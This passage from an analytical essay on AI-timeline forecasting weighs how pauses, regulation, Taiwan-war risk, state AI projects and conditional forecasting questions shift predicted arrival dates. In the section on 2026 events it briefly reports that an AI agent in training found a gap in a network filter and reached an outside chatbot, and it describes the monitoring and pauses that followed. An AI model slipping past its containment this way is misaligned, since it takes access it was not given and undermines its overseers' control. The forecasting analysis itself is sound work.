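The median would move less if pauses were more likely when AI progress is slow, as Alexander expects, because they would mostly delay arrivals that were already late. Other forecasters also think a pause is less likely. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the project gives a 5–20% chance that the plan or something like it will happen. The two estimates cover different agreements and perhaps different periods, but the table shows that the disagreement could move the median by several years.

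### What the events of 2026 should have changed

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest evidence that the hazard rises with capability. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a pause that stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI also required monitoring for training runs with tools above a set level of capability. Staff must pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a monitor's alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

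On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

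A forecaster who had expected a company to pause like this once in ten years should have dropped that estimate, because at that rate the chance of two or more pauses in one year is about 0.5%. But the two pauses lasted only 25 days in total, so they delayed OpenAI by at most that long. If they stopped as small a share of its progress as Anthropic's postponed training run is modelled to stop, the delay was a day or two. The date when the first company reaches the forecast milestone may not have changed.

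The new monitoring could cost more time than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered everything, a fixed budget would buy only 1 ÷ 1.2 as much work, and with compute growing fourfold a year, the delay would be:

log(1.2) ÷ log(4) ≈ 0.13 years, or about seven weeks

The real figure is lower, because monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's compute. Forecasters should therefore expect many more short pauses and a small lasting burden. The evidence for a pause of a year or more is much weaker, because OpenAI resumed quickly both times.

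In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted their companies' past promises to stop at dangerous levels of capability, and threatened action in the Senate. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

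Introducing a bill takes far less support than passing one, so a bill's introduction should change a forecast only slightly. Suppose it raises the chance of a strict American limit before the milestone from 2% to 4%. If the limit would delay AI by at most a year, this adds at most about a week to the average arrival date and leaves the median almost unchanged. If the bill also added one percentage point to the chance of a treaty that delayed AI by 20 years, that would add another ten weeks to the average, so the small chance of a treaty would account for nearly all the effect.

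President Trump, however, told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His opposition should lower the hazard of strict federal limits more in 2027 and 2028 than afterwards, because his term ends in January 2029. Suppose a forecaster had put that hazard at 8% a year and now lowers it to 2% for 2027 and 2028. The chance of such limits by the end of 2028 falls from 15% to 4%, but the chance by the end of 2034 falls only from 47% to 41%.

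If each limit would cause a one-year delay, a milestone due at the end of 2028 would arrive on average about six weeks earlier than under the old estimate, and one due at the end of 2034 would arrive three or four weeks earlier. In July, Axios had described the same administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. A serious accident could change its position again, so the update could also reverse quickly.

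### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A forecast can itself provoke a response. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. The group behind it now campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments took the forecast's early dates seriously enough to impose that delay, the dates would turn out wrong.

Schubert points out that this gives people a reason to state warnings as predictions. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" is not very alarming. An unconditional prediction of disaster may do more to prevent one. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post that builds on Schubert's, instead recommends conditional predictions, with separate forecasts for what happens with and without a response.

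An accurate unconditional forecast is often still possible. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Publishing a probability p makes the chance of a slowdown p ÷ 2. The true probability is then:

0.6 × (1 − p ÷ 2) + 0.1 × (p ÷ 2) = 0.6 − 0.25p

If the forecaster publishes 60%, the true probability becomes 45%. If the forecaster publishes 48%, the true probability becomes 48%, so the forecast is still correct after people react to it. A commenter on the blog post explains that such a fixed point always exists if the true probability changes smoothly with the published one. It may not exist if the response is all or nothing. For example, suppose governments slowed AI down if and only if the forecast was above 50%, and this cut the true probability from 60% to 10%. Then no published forecast would be correct.

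So far there is little sign that forecasts have caused much delay. OpenAI paused after security failures, and the survey the *AI 2027* forecasters tracked showed no rise in public concern. Forecasters can probably treat the effect as small for now, but it would grow if governments based policy on published dates.

How these forecasts should be scored depends on what they claim. An unconditional forecast should be scored on what happened, even if it helped cause the slowdown that made it wrong. A warning that prevents a disaster may be very valuable, but that shouldn't raise its accuracy score. Otherwise, any forecaster whose predicted date passed without the event could take credit for averting it.

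A forecast that assumes no slowdown should not be scored if one occurs, but this works only if the forecaster has defined a slowdown in advance. The forecaster should also publish the probability of a slowdown, which can be scored whether or not one occurs. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome and where lower is better, a forecaster who gave a slowdown a 24% chance would score 0.58 if it happened and 0.06 if it didn't.

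AI progress before a slowdown is also evidence of how accurate a forecast was. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had advanced at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In November, they used estimates from METR to conclude that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. If governments halted AI development tomorrow, nobody could check the scenario's later dates, but these comparisons would still show how well it had predicted progress until then.

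## Whether forecasts count delays but not accelerations

When forecasters adjust a timeline for outside events, they usually make it later. *AI 2027*, for example, assumes that several causes of delay won't occur but doesn't mention any event that would speed AI up. Barnett's ten-year allowance also covered only delays and model errors. Critics object that a forecaster who lowers the probability of AI to account for a possible depression should also raise it to account for a possible boom. Otherwise the predicted date will be too late, even if every estimate in the forecast is correct.

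The objection that forecasts count delays but not accelerations applies mainly to lists of events that forecasters add to a finished forecast. Some models already include a source of acceleration, such as the investment surge in Davidson's model.

### The rerailment argument

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied in five ways for the world to be derailed from reaching transformative AGI by 2043. One critic proposed adding "rerailment", the chance that something equally extreme puts a world that is behind schedule back on track. The critic gave three examples:

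- an international race to build AGI, like the space race
- a superhuman but expensive AGI that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs
- economic growth fast enough to pour investment into AI

If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. The forecast then becomes:

P(on track) × P(not derailed) + P(not on track) × P(rerailed)

= 1.1% × 38% + 98.9% × 14% ≈ 14%

This is more than thirty times the original 0.4%. Even if the three boosts were only 1% each, they would raise the forecast to about 3%. One extra percentage point from any source would more than triple the original 0.4%.

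Accelerations have such a large effect here because the paper gives an almost 99% chance that progress will fall behind schedule. The table compares this estimate with that of a forecaster who sees a 60% chance that progress will stay on schedule.

| | 1.1% on track | 60% on track |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to a 62% chance of derailment | 0.7 points | 37 points |
| Gained from a 3% chance of rerailment | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |

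An optimist can leave out boosts at little cost, but a pessimist can't.

The critic's 14% is still much too high for anyone who accepts the paper's view of the technology, because it assumes that a boost always closes the gap, however wide. The critic acknowledged that worlds behind schedule would often miss the deadline by decades. Sanders guessed a 3% chance of transformative AGI by 2053, so a boost that was certain to save ten years would raise the 2043 forecast to about 3%. If the boost has only a 14% chance of happening, the forecast is:

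0.86 × 0.4% + 0.14 × 3% ≈ 0.8%

The boosts then double the forecast instead of multiplying it by thirty. Even if the boosts saved 57 years, the forecast would reach only about 6%, because the paper gives a 41% chance of arrival by 2100. The critic's formula also treats rerailed worlds as safe from derailment, although an arms race could easily lead to a war.

### How the authors replied

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not explicitly assign any probability to these events. One of them conceded that doing so was "very reasonable" and would give much higher numbers.

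But they had allowed for some acceleration elsewhere. Sanders explained that when they estimated the technical steps, they assumed early AGI would "rapidly accelerate progress and investment". Those estimates already cover part of two of the critic's examples, the expensive AGI and the investment boom, so adding 5% for each would count some of the same acceleration twice. Of the critic's examples, the arms race is the one they most clearly left out.

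Sanders also doubted that early AGI would speed up research much. If labour and capital contribute equally, making researchers four times as productive only doubles output (4^0.5 = 2), and researchers still need chips for their experiments. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is somewhat weaker now that AI is speeding up its own development, although the need for chips remains.

Another critic pointed out that a war over Taiwan might make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The paper gives the harm from war its own step, but any benefit would have to be included implicitly in the earlier steps. When one of the authors asked for odds, the critic guessed a 20% chance that an invasion would help, with a higher chance if the war began by about 2030 and a chance near zero if it began in 2041.

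The effect on the forecast depends on how much a war would help, as well as on the 20% chance that it would. If a war over Taiwan has a 30% chance of happening, a helpful war has a 6% chance. To add one percentage point to the forecast, it would have to raise the probability of transformative AGI by about 17 points. An increase that large is hard to believe, because the war would also cut off most new AI chips.

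### Will the American government build it?

The most discussed source of acceleration is a large state programme. In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Metaculus users were more sceptical in 2025, giving a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI.

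*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a more structured attempt, a 2025 workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The milestone was AIR-10, an AI that makes the leading algorithm researchers ten times as fast. In principle, a team with this AI should achieve as much in one week as a team without modern AI achieves in ten. The organisers asked:

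> Imagine that AIR-10 is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035.

Participants then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

The participants met online for three hours. They first made estimates alone, then saw one another's reasons, along with data on 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates. The average final estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The interval is the average range in which participants thought a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer would fall. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%.

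| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company compelled by law | 3% |

The historical rates varied widely. The government had led 78% of megaprojects but 23% of past AI developments, and a statistical tool that weighted all five categories of innovation equally gave 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of these data, but their first estimates closely predicted their final ones. The 34% therefore mostly reflects what they believed before seeing the data.

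A forecaster can't treat the 34% as the probability of a boost, because the question assumes that AIR-10 arrives by 2035. If a state project makes early arrival more likely, it will be overrepresented among the futures where AI arrives early. Suppose AIR-10 has an 80% chance of arriving in time if a state project is in the lead and a 60% chance if a company is. A 28% chance of a state project taking the lead is then enough to produce the workshop's answer:

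0.28 × 80% ÷ (0.28 × 80% + 0.72 × 60%) ≈ 34%

The overall chance of arrival by 2035 would be about 66%, six points higher than without any state project.

The definition of a government-led project also differs from the definition of a boost. If the government took control of a company's training run without adding chips or staff, the project would count as government-led but might not speed anything up. It wouldn't count if the government found the company more electricity and left the company in charge, even though AI might arrive earlier as a result.

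Four participants expected the government to support private companies rather than lead a project itself. Four also argued that AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could act. Suppose the chance of a state project is 10% if AIR-10 arrives by 2028 and 50% if it arrives later. The overall chance of a state project is then 34% for someone who thinks arrival by 2028 is 40% likely, but 18% for someone who thinks it is 80% likely. Forecasters who now expect automated AI research in 2027 should therefore put the chance of a state project well below the workshop's estimate.

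### How many years a national project could save

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated how much compute an American project could assemble with ample money and political support. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP and the Apollo programme cost 0.8%. The Apollo share would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going to hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computation every year. A 100-day training run on those chips would use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

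They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales and assumed that the project took over most of the AI chips in the United States, which gave 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply this.

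Consolidation alone would account for about one of the two years. Putting America's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equal to 12 to 14 months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. The rest would have to come from devoting a larger share of the compute to a single training run.

Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan, which might lead to such a project, could also stop Nvidia from supplying the chips. Developers also need time for smaller trial runs before they scale up that far, so two years of extra compute growth might save less than two years.

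State money would add less now than in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in American AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, already well above Apollo's peak. If the government added another 0.8% and the extra money bought chips at the same price, compute would eventually be 57% higher:

log(2.2 ÷ 1.4) ÷ log(4) ≈ 0.33 years, or about four months

Even four months may be too generous. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that speeding up chip production further would require "dramatic economic changes". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the next obstacle. More power is available to a developer willing to pay for new power stations, but only with three to five years' notice, according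 to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*

State money would matter more in a crash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of the largest technology companies would soon spend more on capital than they earned from operations. If lenders then withdrew, a state programme could replace some of the lost investment. The programme would mainly shorten a delay, which a forecaster who listed it only as an acceleration would miss.

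Consolidation also loses value over time, because the leading company is already gaining a larger share of the world's chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leader's share 1.5-fold a year until the end of 2027. If these rates continued and consolidation multiplied the leader's compute by 4.5, its compute after t years would be:

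without a project = (2.25 × 1.5)^t

with a project = 4.5 × 2.25^t

The project grows more slowly because it has already taken over the other companies' chips. The table shows the time saved if compute is the only factor that matters.

| Milestone due without a project | Saved if consolidation is immediate | Saved if it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 12 months | None |
| In 2 years | 10 months | 10 months |
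| In 3 years | 4 months | 4 months |
| In 4 years | None | None |

The last row assumes that one company would end up with nearly all the chips anyway. Competition would probably prevent that, so a project could still save some time on distant milestones.

A 14% chance of a consortium that saves ten months would bring a milestone two years away forward by roughly six weeks on average. A 4% annual risk of a Taiwan war that causes a 17-month delay would push the same milestone back by about as much, so a forecaster who includes the war but not the consortium would leave out an effect of similar size. But 14% is probably too high for a consortium that has to form within about a year. At 3%, the consortium would bring the milestone forward by little more than a week on average.

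### Why delays can deserve more weight

A boost can't save more time than remains before the milestone, but a delay can last indefinitely. If progress doubles in speed, a five-year wait becomes two and a half years. If progress halves in speed, the wait becomes ten years, and if progress stops for good, the milestone never arrives. Suppose doubling and halving each have a 10% chance, and otherwise nothing changes:

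mean arrival = 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.25 years

The median stays at five years, but the mean moves three months later even though the forecaster treated boosts and slowdowns equally. A long late tail is therefore not a sign of bias.

Forecasts should still include boosts, because they determine the early part of the distribution. In the same example, the 10% chance of arrival within four years comes entirely from the boost, so a forecaster who listed only the slowdown would put that chance at zero. That error would badly mislead a government deciding how soon it needs safety rules, but it might hardly matter to a pension fund that cares about the average.

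Delays may also deserve more weight because AI companies already work close to their maximum speed. AI spending is now a larger share of GDP than spending on the Apollo program was, so a government has less room to speed AI up than to slow it down. This argument was weaker when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper in 2023, because companies spent far less then.

A state project could slow AI down. Participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* noted that government laboratories lack leading AI researchers, that Congress can be slow to approve money and that rivalry could make a consortium ineffective. Researchers might resign if the government nationalised their company. Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful project, and one warned that such control might exclude foreign nationals, who make up much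 of the staff at leading companies.

Secrecy could cancel the benefit of consolidation fairly easily. After two years, the project in the table would have twice the compute the leading company would otherwise have had. If algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, slowing that rate to about 2.5-fold for those two years would offset the advantage, because (3.5 ÷ 2.5)² ≈ 2. Security rules that kept researchers from sharing ideas might slow progress that much, although nobody has measured the effect.

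A government that controls the project can also stop it. The workshop's definition of "government-led" requires this power, so any project that meets the definition would make an official pause easier.

### A fair list of events

A fair list would include the closest opposite of each delay and note what the forecast already covers. For the events that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered, it might look like this:

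| Delay | Closest opposite | What a forecast may already include |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Investment boom | A boom, if the trend starts in 2023 or later |
| War that cuts chip supply | Arms race without a war | Some existing rivalry with China |
| Strict regulation | State project or faster permits for power plants | Current laws and subsidies |
| AI persuades people to slow down | AI speeds up research | The speed-up, in many models |
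| Severe pandemic | None of similar size | Covid-19, if the trend starts before 2020 |

The list of events doesn't need equal numbers of delays and boosts. A pandemic has no obvious opposite, and a forecaster who extends a trend from the current boom has more reason to include the end of that boom than the start of another. Each event needs a probability, a likely start date and an estimated effect on the speed of progress. Forecasters should apply the same minimum size to delays and boosts, so if they include six-week pauses, they should also include six-week gains.

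An event that could work in either direction should appear once, with a range of effects. Suppose a war over Taiwan has an 80% chance of delaying AI by 17 months and a 20% chance of bringing it forward by six months. The average delay is:

0.8 × 17 − 0.2 × 6 ≈ 12 months

If a forecaster counted the full 17 months as a delay and listed an arms race separately as a boost, they would overstate the harm from the war and might count its benefit in futures where no war happens.

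## Conditional forecasting questions and conditional trees

A forecaster who isn't sure whether a war over Taiwan would delay AI or bring it forward can ask other people, usually with a conditional question. Respondents forecast the same outcome twice, once assuming the war happens and once assuming it doesn't. The difference between the two forecasts can reflect the causes of the war as well as its effects.

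### How a conditional pair works

Metaculus calls these questions conditional pairs. Each has a parent question about the event and a child question about the outcome. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Google's owner, Alphabet, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the Alphabet outcome a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition was met. Similarly, conditional prediction markets return traders' money if the condition isn't met.

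Metaculus later added pairs in which the answer to the child question can be a number or a date, so forecasters can enter a whole probability distribution for each branch. Questions about when AI will arrive need this format because their answers are dates.

As of June 2026, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' conditional pair *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 10% chance if China disavows force and a 41% chance if it doesn't.

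### Evidence and cause

A government that plans to invade is unlikely to disavow force, so a disavowal would be evidence that China had no such plan. These forecasts therefore don't imply that the disavowal itself would reduce the risk by 31 points.

The table shows 1,000 imaginary futures in which a disavowal has no effect. The Chinese government invades in 5% of the futures where it wants peace and 55% of those where it is prepared to fight, whatever it has promised.

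| | Government wants peace | Government prepared to fight | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China disavows force | 90 futures | 10 futures | 10% |
| China doesn't disavow force | 252 futures | 648 futures | 41% |

The result matches the Metaculus forecasts exactly. If foreign pressure made China disavow force in all 1,000 futures, the overall chance of an invasion would stay at 38%. A real disavowal might still reduce the risk, for example by making an invasion more embarrassing, but the pair of forecasts can't show by how much.

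Dynomight, in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, uses statistical notation to distinguish P(A|B), the chance of A if you observe B, from P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. Suppose traders bet on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump imposing a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting. But they would also reason that a president who ordered a no-fly zone was probably inclined to take other risks, so the price would reflect both that danger and his appetite for risk.

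The conversion to an unconditional AI date described earlier requires ordinary conditional forecasts, but a legislator deciding whether to pass a law needs to know what effects the law would have.

### When fast progress leads to the law

The difference can be large enough to reverse the apparent effect of a law. Suppose AI progress is fast in 50 of 100 possible futures and slow in the other 50. Fast progress alarms legislators, so a strict law passes by the end of 2028 in 30 of the fast futures but only 5 of the slow ones. The law always delays the milestone by two years.

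| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 30 futures, arrival in 2031 | 5 futures, arrival in 2041 | 2031 |
| No law | 20 futures, arrival in 2029 | 45 futures, arrival in 2039 | 2039 |

Accurate forecasters would give a median of 2031 if the law passes and 2039 if it doesn't. A reader who mistook the gap for the law's effect would conclude that the law makes AI arrive eight years earlier.

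One remedy is to add a measure of AI progress to the condition. Question writers could ask for the date with and without a law, given that METR's time horizon had passed a stated length by the end of 2027. Forecasters would then compare futures in which AI was about equally advanced. In the table, comparing only the fast futures gives the correct delay of two years.

Choosing an event that will happen well before the outcome also helps, since a later outcome can't cause an earlier event. Dynomight points out that this doesn't remove hidden causes. A government might pass a law because secret tests had shown that AI was close to automating its own research. The law would be a sign of short timelines even to forecasters who knew every public measurement.

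The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using conditional markets to guide decisions, had already listed "decision selection bias" among their problems in the slides for his talk *Conditional Markets*. One of the examples was a market on whether moving troops would make war more likely. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson's reply to Dynomight on Overcoming Bias, recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing when the decision is about to be made, so that the price already reflects most of what the decision could reveal. This might work for a pause at an AI company if its staff could trade, but for a war over Taiwan it would require Chinese officials to bet on their own plans.

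Randomising the decision is a more reliable solution. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the coin makes the choice, so they can't infer anything about anyone's plans from which policy is chosen. But both dice show one only once in 36 rolls on average, so the bets on each policy would count only once in 72. Legislatures are also unlikely to decide AI laws by coin flip, and nobody can randomise whether a war happens.

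Giving the market control over the decision doesn't solve the problem either. Dynomight imagines a bent coin that a trader thinks has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract pays $1 for heads, but the flip happens only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. The trader should offer more than 40 cents, because a high final price would suggest other traders had good evidence for heads. Similarly, if a government promised to adopt a law only when traders expected it to delay AI by a year, traders would have a reason to bid above their own estimates of the delay. One commenter replied that this incentive disappears near the threshold, where a trader's own purchase could trigger the flip.

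### The conditional trees study

A conditional question is useful only if it is about an event that matters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such events. The outcome it studied was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but the same method would work for AI timelines.

1. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would change their estimate a lot and that they thought at least 10% likely. The researchers suggested events by 2030, 2050 and 2070, but largely let interviewees choose their own dates.
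2. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose a shorter list.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list. Eleven experts each answered a random selection.

A conditional tree joins several such events. It splits into two branches at each event, and each path ends with a probability of the final outcome.

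### How to calculate the value of a question

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer to a question would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome, on average. The uncertainty of a forecast with probability p is its entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. The value of information is the current entropy minus the average entropy after learning the answer. The paper's formula uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and gives the same result. Dividing the value of information by the current entropy gives the percentage of the uncertainty that the question would remove.

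Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by 2035 without a strict law and a 20% chance with one, and gives the law a 20% chance of passing. The overall forecast is 52%, and:

entropy now = H(52%) ≈ 0.999

average entropy after the answer = 0.2 × H(20%) + 0.8 × H(60%) ≈ 0.921

value of information ≈ 0.078, or 7.8% of the uncertainty

The same forecaster might see a 2% chance of a war that would cut the 52% forecast to 5%. The war would change the forecast more than the law would, but a question about it would remove only about 1.6% of the uncertainty, because the war probably won't happen. A question about an unlikely event can therefore score low even if the event would have a very large effect.

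### Which questions scored highest

The table shows the average percentage of uncertainty about extinction that selected questions would remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the global response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
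| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| High AI spending, difficult safety problems and little political attention by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI that experts trust to be safe by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI arms race with no clear leader by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal limits on compute in the United States by 2050 | 0.1% | Not asked |

The last question came from Metaculus and was one of ten popular platform questions used for comparison. According to the superforecasters, nine of the 13 new questions that reached the longer survey were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). The new questions that resolve later were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

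The popular questions were a weak baseline because nobody had chosen them for what they reveal about extinction. They included whether AI could generate a full film and whether a language model could beat a top chess player. The result is useful but unsurprising evidence that people can write more relevant questions when they try.

The ranking is fragile. One superforecaster gave the question about voting and travel a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Those answers implied that the question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. The same person's answers in the one-minute round had implied a reduction of 1.8%. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' quick and slower ratings was 0.03, although their ratings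 of the later questions were much more stable.

Forecasters also struggled to keep their answers consistent. For example, someone might give extinction a 1% chance, an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens. These answers can't all be right, because the last two imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The survey checked for this error and prompted people to revise their answers.

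The question about safe AGI shows that people treat conditions as evidence. On average, assuming there would be no safe AGI by 2070 made experts more worried about extinction but superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind. Neither group was making a mistake, because the researchers had not required the links in their trees to be causal.

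### Policy and shocks in the study

Several of the 75 questions concerned outside events that could change AI timelines. The arms race question would resolve yes if the American and Chinese governments each spent at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over two years while scientific collaboration between the countries halved and their economies stayed similar in size. High private investment with no dominant company would also resolve it yes. Both groups gave this a 38% or 39% chance, but it barely changed their estimates of extinction risk.

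For other questions, the team left the original shock out of the resolution rules. One expert proposed an AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to cooperate closely. The final question is only whether an international AI organisation exists by 2050 with both countries as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand the risks. Another question resolves yes if private AI investment falls below its 2018 level or if experts lose faith in deep learning, so a forecast of it can't separate a financial crash from a technical failure.

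Arms races and compute limits scored low, but they may still matter for AI dates. A compute limit could delay AI by years without changing the extinction forecast of someone who already puts the risk at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average. To find the best questions about timelines, researchers would have to repeat the survey with an outcome such as "the milestone arrives by 2035".

A tree could also help with shocks that overlap. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the chance of extinction in each. They thought the chance of extinction would be 10.7 times their current estimate if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. Forecasters could do the same for war, recession, strict regulation and a state project. This would keep them from adding together delays that happen at the same time. However, the number of combinations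 grows quickly with the number of events, and ten events would have 1,024.

### Live questions about AI dates and shocks

The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is directly about the effect of a shock. If war breaks out, its creator plans to settle it using Metaculus' forecast of when AGI will arrive, or some other measure if the Metaculus question has already resolved. If there is no war, traders get their stakes back.

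This rule doesn't isolate the effect of the war. A company could release a much better model in the same month and move the Metaculus forecast earlier. The forecast also includes some chance of war before one starts, so if forecasters were 90% sure of a war the day before it began, the forecast date would hardly move when the war started, even if the war caused a long delay. One trader commented that nobody can know what would have happened without the war. The creator is open to changing the rules, which makes the 18% price harder to interpret.

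War and market crashes also appear on Metaculus' main AI questions, but only in lists of "key factors" that users vote on. In February 2026, the factors on *When will the first general AI system be devised* included a war with Taiwan, with 83 votes, and a loss of funding after an AI bubble bursts, with 14. Both carried the label "Earlier", though a funding crash seems more likely to delay AI. The list on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) included an apparent joke, an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, with 22 votes. These lists show which events users think about, but not how likely each event is or when AI would arrive if it happened.

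The Metaculus question on compute limits could be the parent in a conditional pair about regulation, but its definition is a poor fit. Any legal limit on the computing hardware available to a person or company would count, even one imposed by a single town, but a national ban on training advanced AI would count only if it also limited hardware.

Some Metaculus questions take AGI as the condition and a later event as the outcome. *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* is about wars that follow AGI, so it can't show how much a war would delay AGI. In November 2025, the forecast on a related question by will_aldred (2024) was a 6% chance that an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI.

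Conditional questions attract far fewer people than unconditional ones. For comparison, the table includes an unconditional Manifold question, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*

| Question | Condition | People | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of general AI | None | About 1,800 | April 2033 |
| Invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | None | 938 | 32% |
| World War III within five years of AGI | AGI arrives | 36 | 10% |
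| Invasion of Taiwan | China disavows force or doesn't | 19 | 10% or 41% |
| War shortens AI timelines | War over Taiwan | 15 | 18% |

When a group of forecasters is small, one or two people can move its forecast, and the group is less likely to include anyone who knows about both chip supply and AI research.

### Incentives on unlikely branches

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a branch that probably won't occur. If a disavowal by China has a 5% chance, Metaculus will probably never score that branch's 10% forecast, and an hour spent improving it adds one-nineteenth as much to a forecaster's expected score as an hour spent on the other branch. Someone who wants to influence policy could also enter a misleading forecast on the unlikely branch with little risk to their score.

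Traders also have to tie up their money. Manifold's market on war and AI timelines is listed to close in 2070, so traders could wait more than forty years to get their stakes back. Bets on AI companies' next models pay out much sooner, and The Information reports that those on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists whether the AI bubble will pop among the questions it would most like markets to answer. It complains that many such questions are conditional, slow or hard to resolve, while prediction markets can make money from sports.

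Paying forecasters for their time avoids part of this problem. McCaslin and colleagues paid a fixed sum for completing the survey, so participants earned the same for an unlikely branch as for a likely one. The 2025 workshop on a government-led AI project had a small group compare reasons and revise their answers. Neither method rewards accuracy directly, but both can get careful answers about a war that traders in a market would neglect.

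The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and perhaps using language models to help. They also propose asking the same people again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted. A survey on AI timelines could run this test sooner by using questions that resolve by the end of 2027. If forecasters expected a law to add three years to their timelines but added only six months after it passed, their other conditional forecasts would deserve less trust.

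## Judgmental adjustments to a model's output

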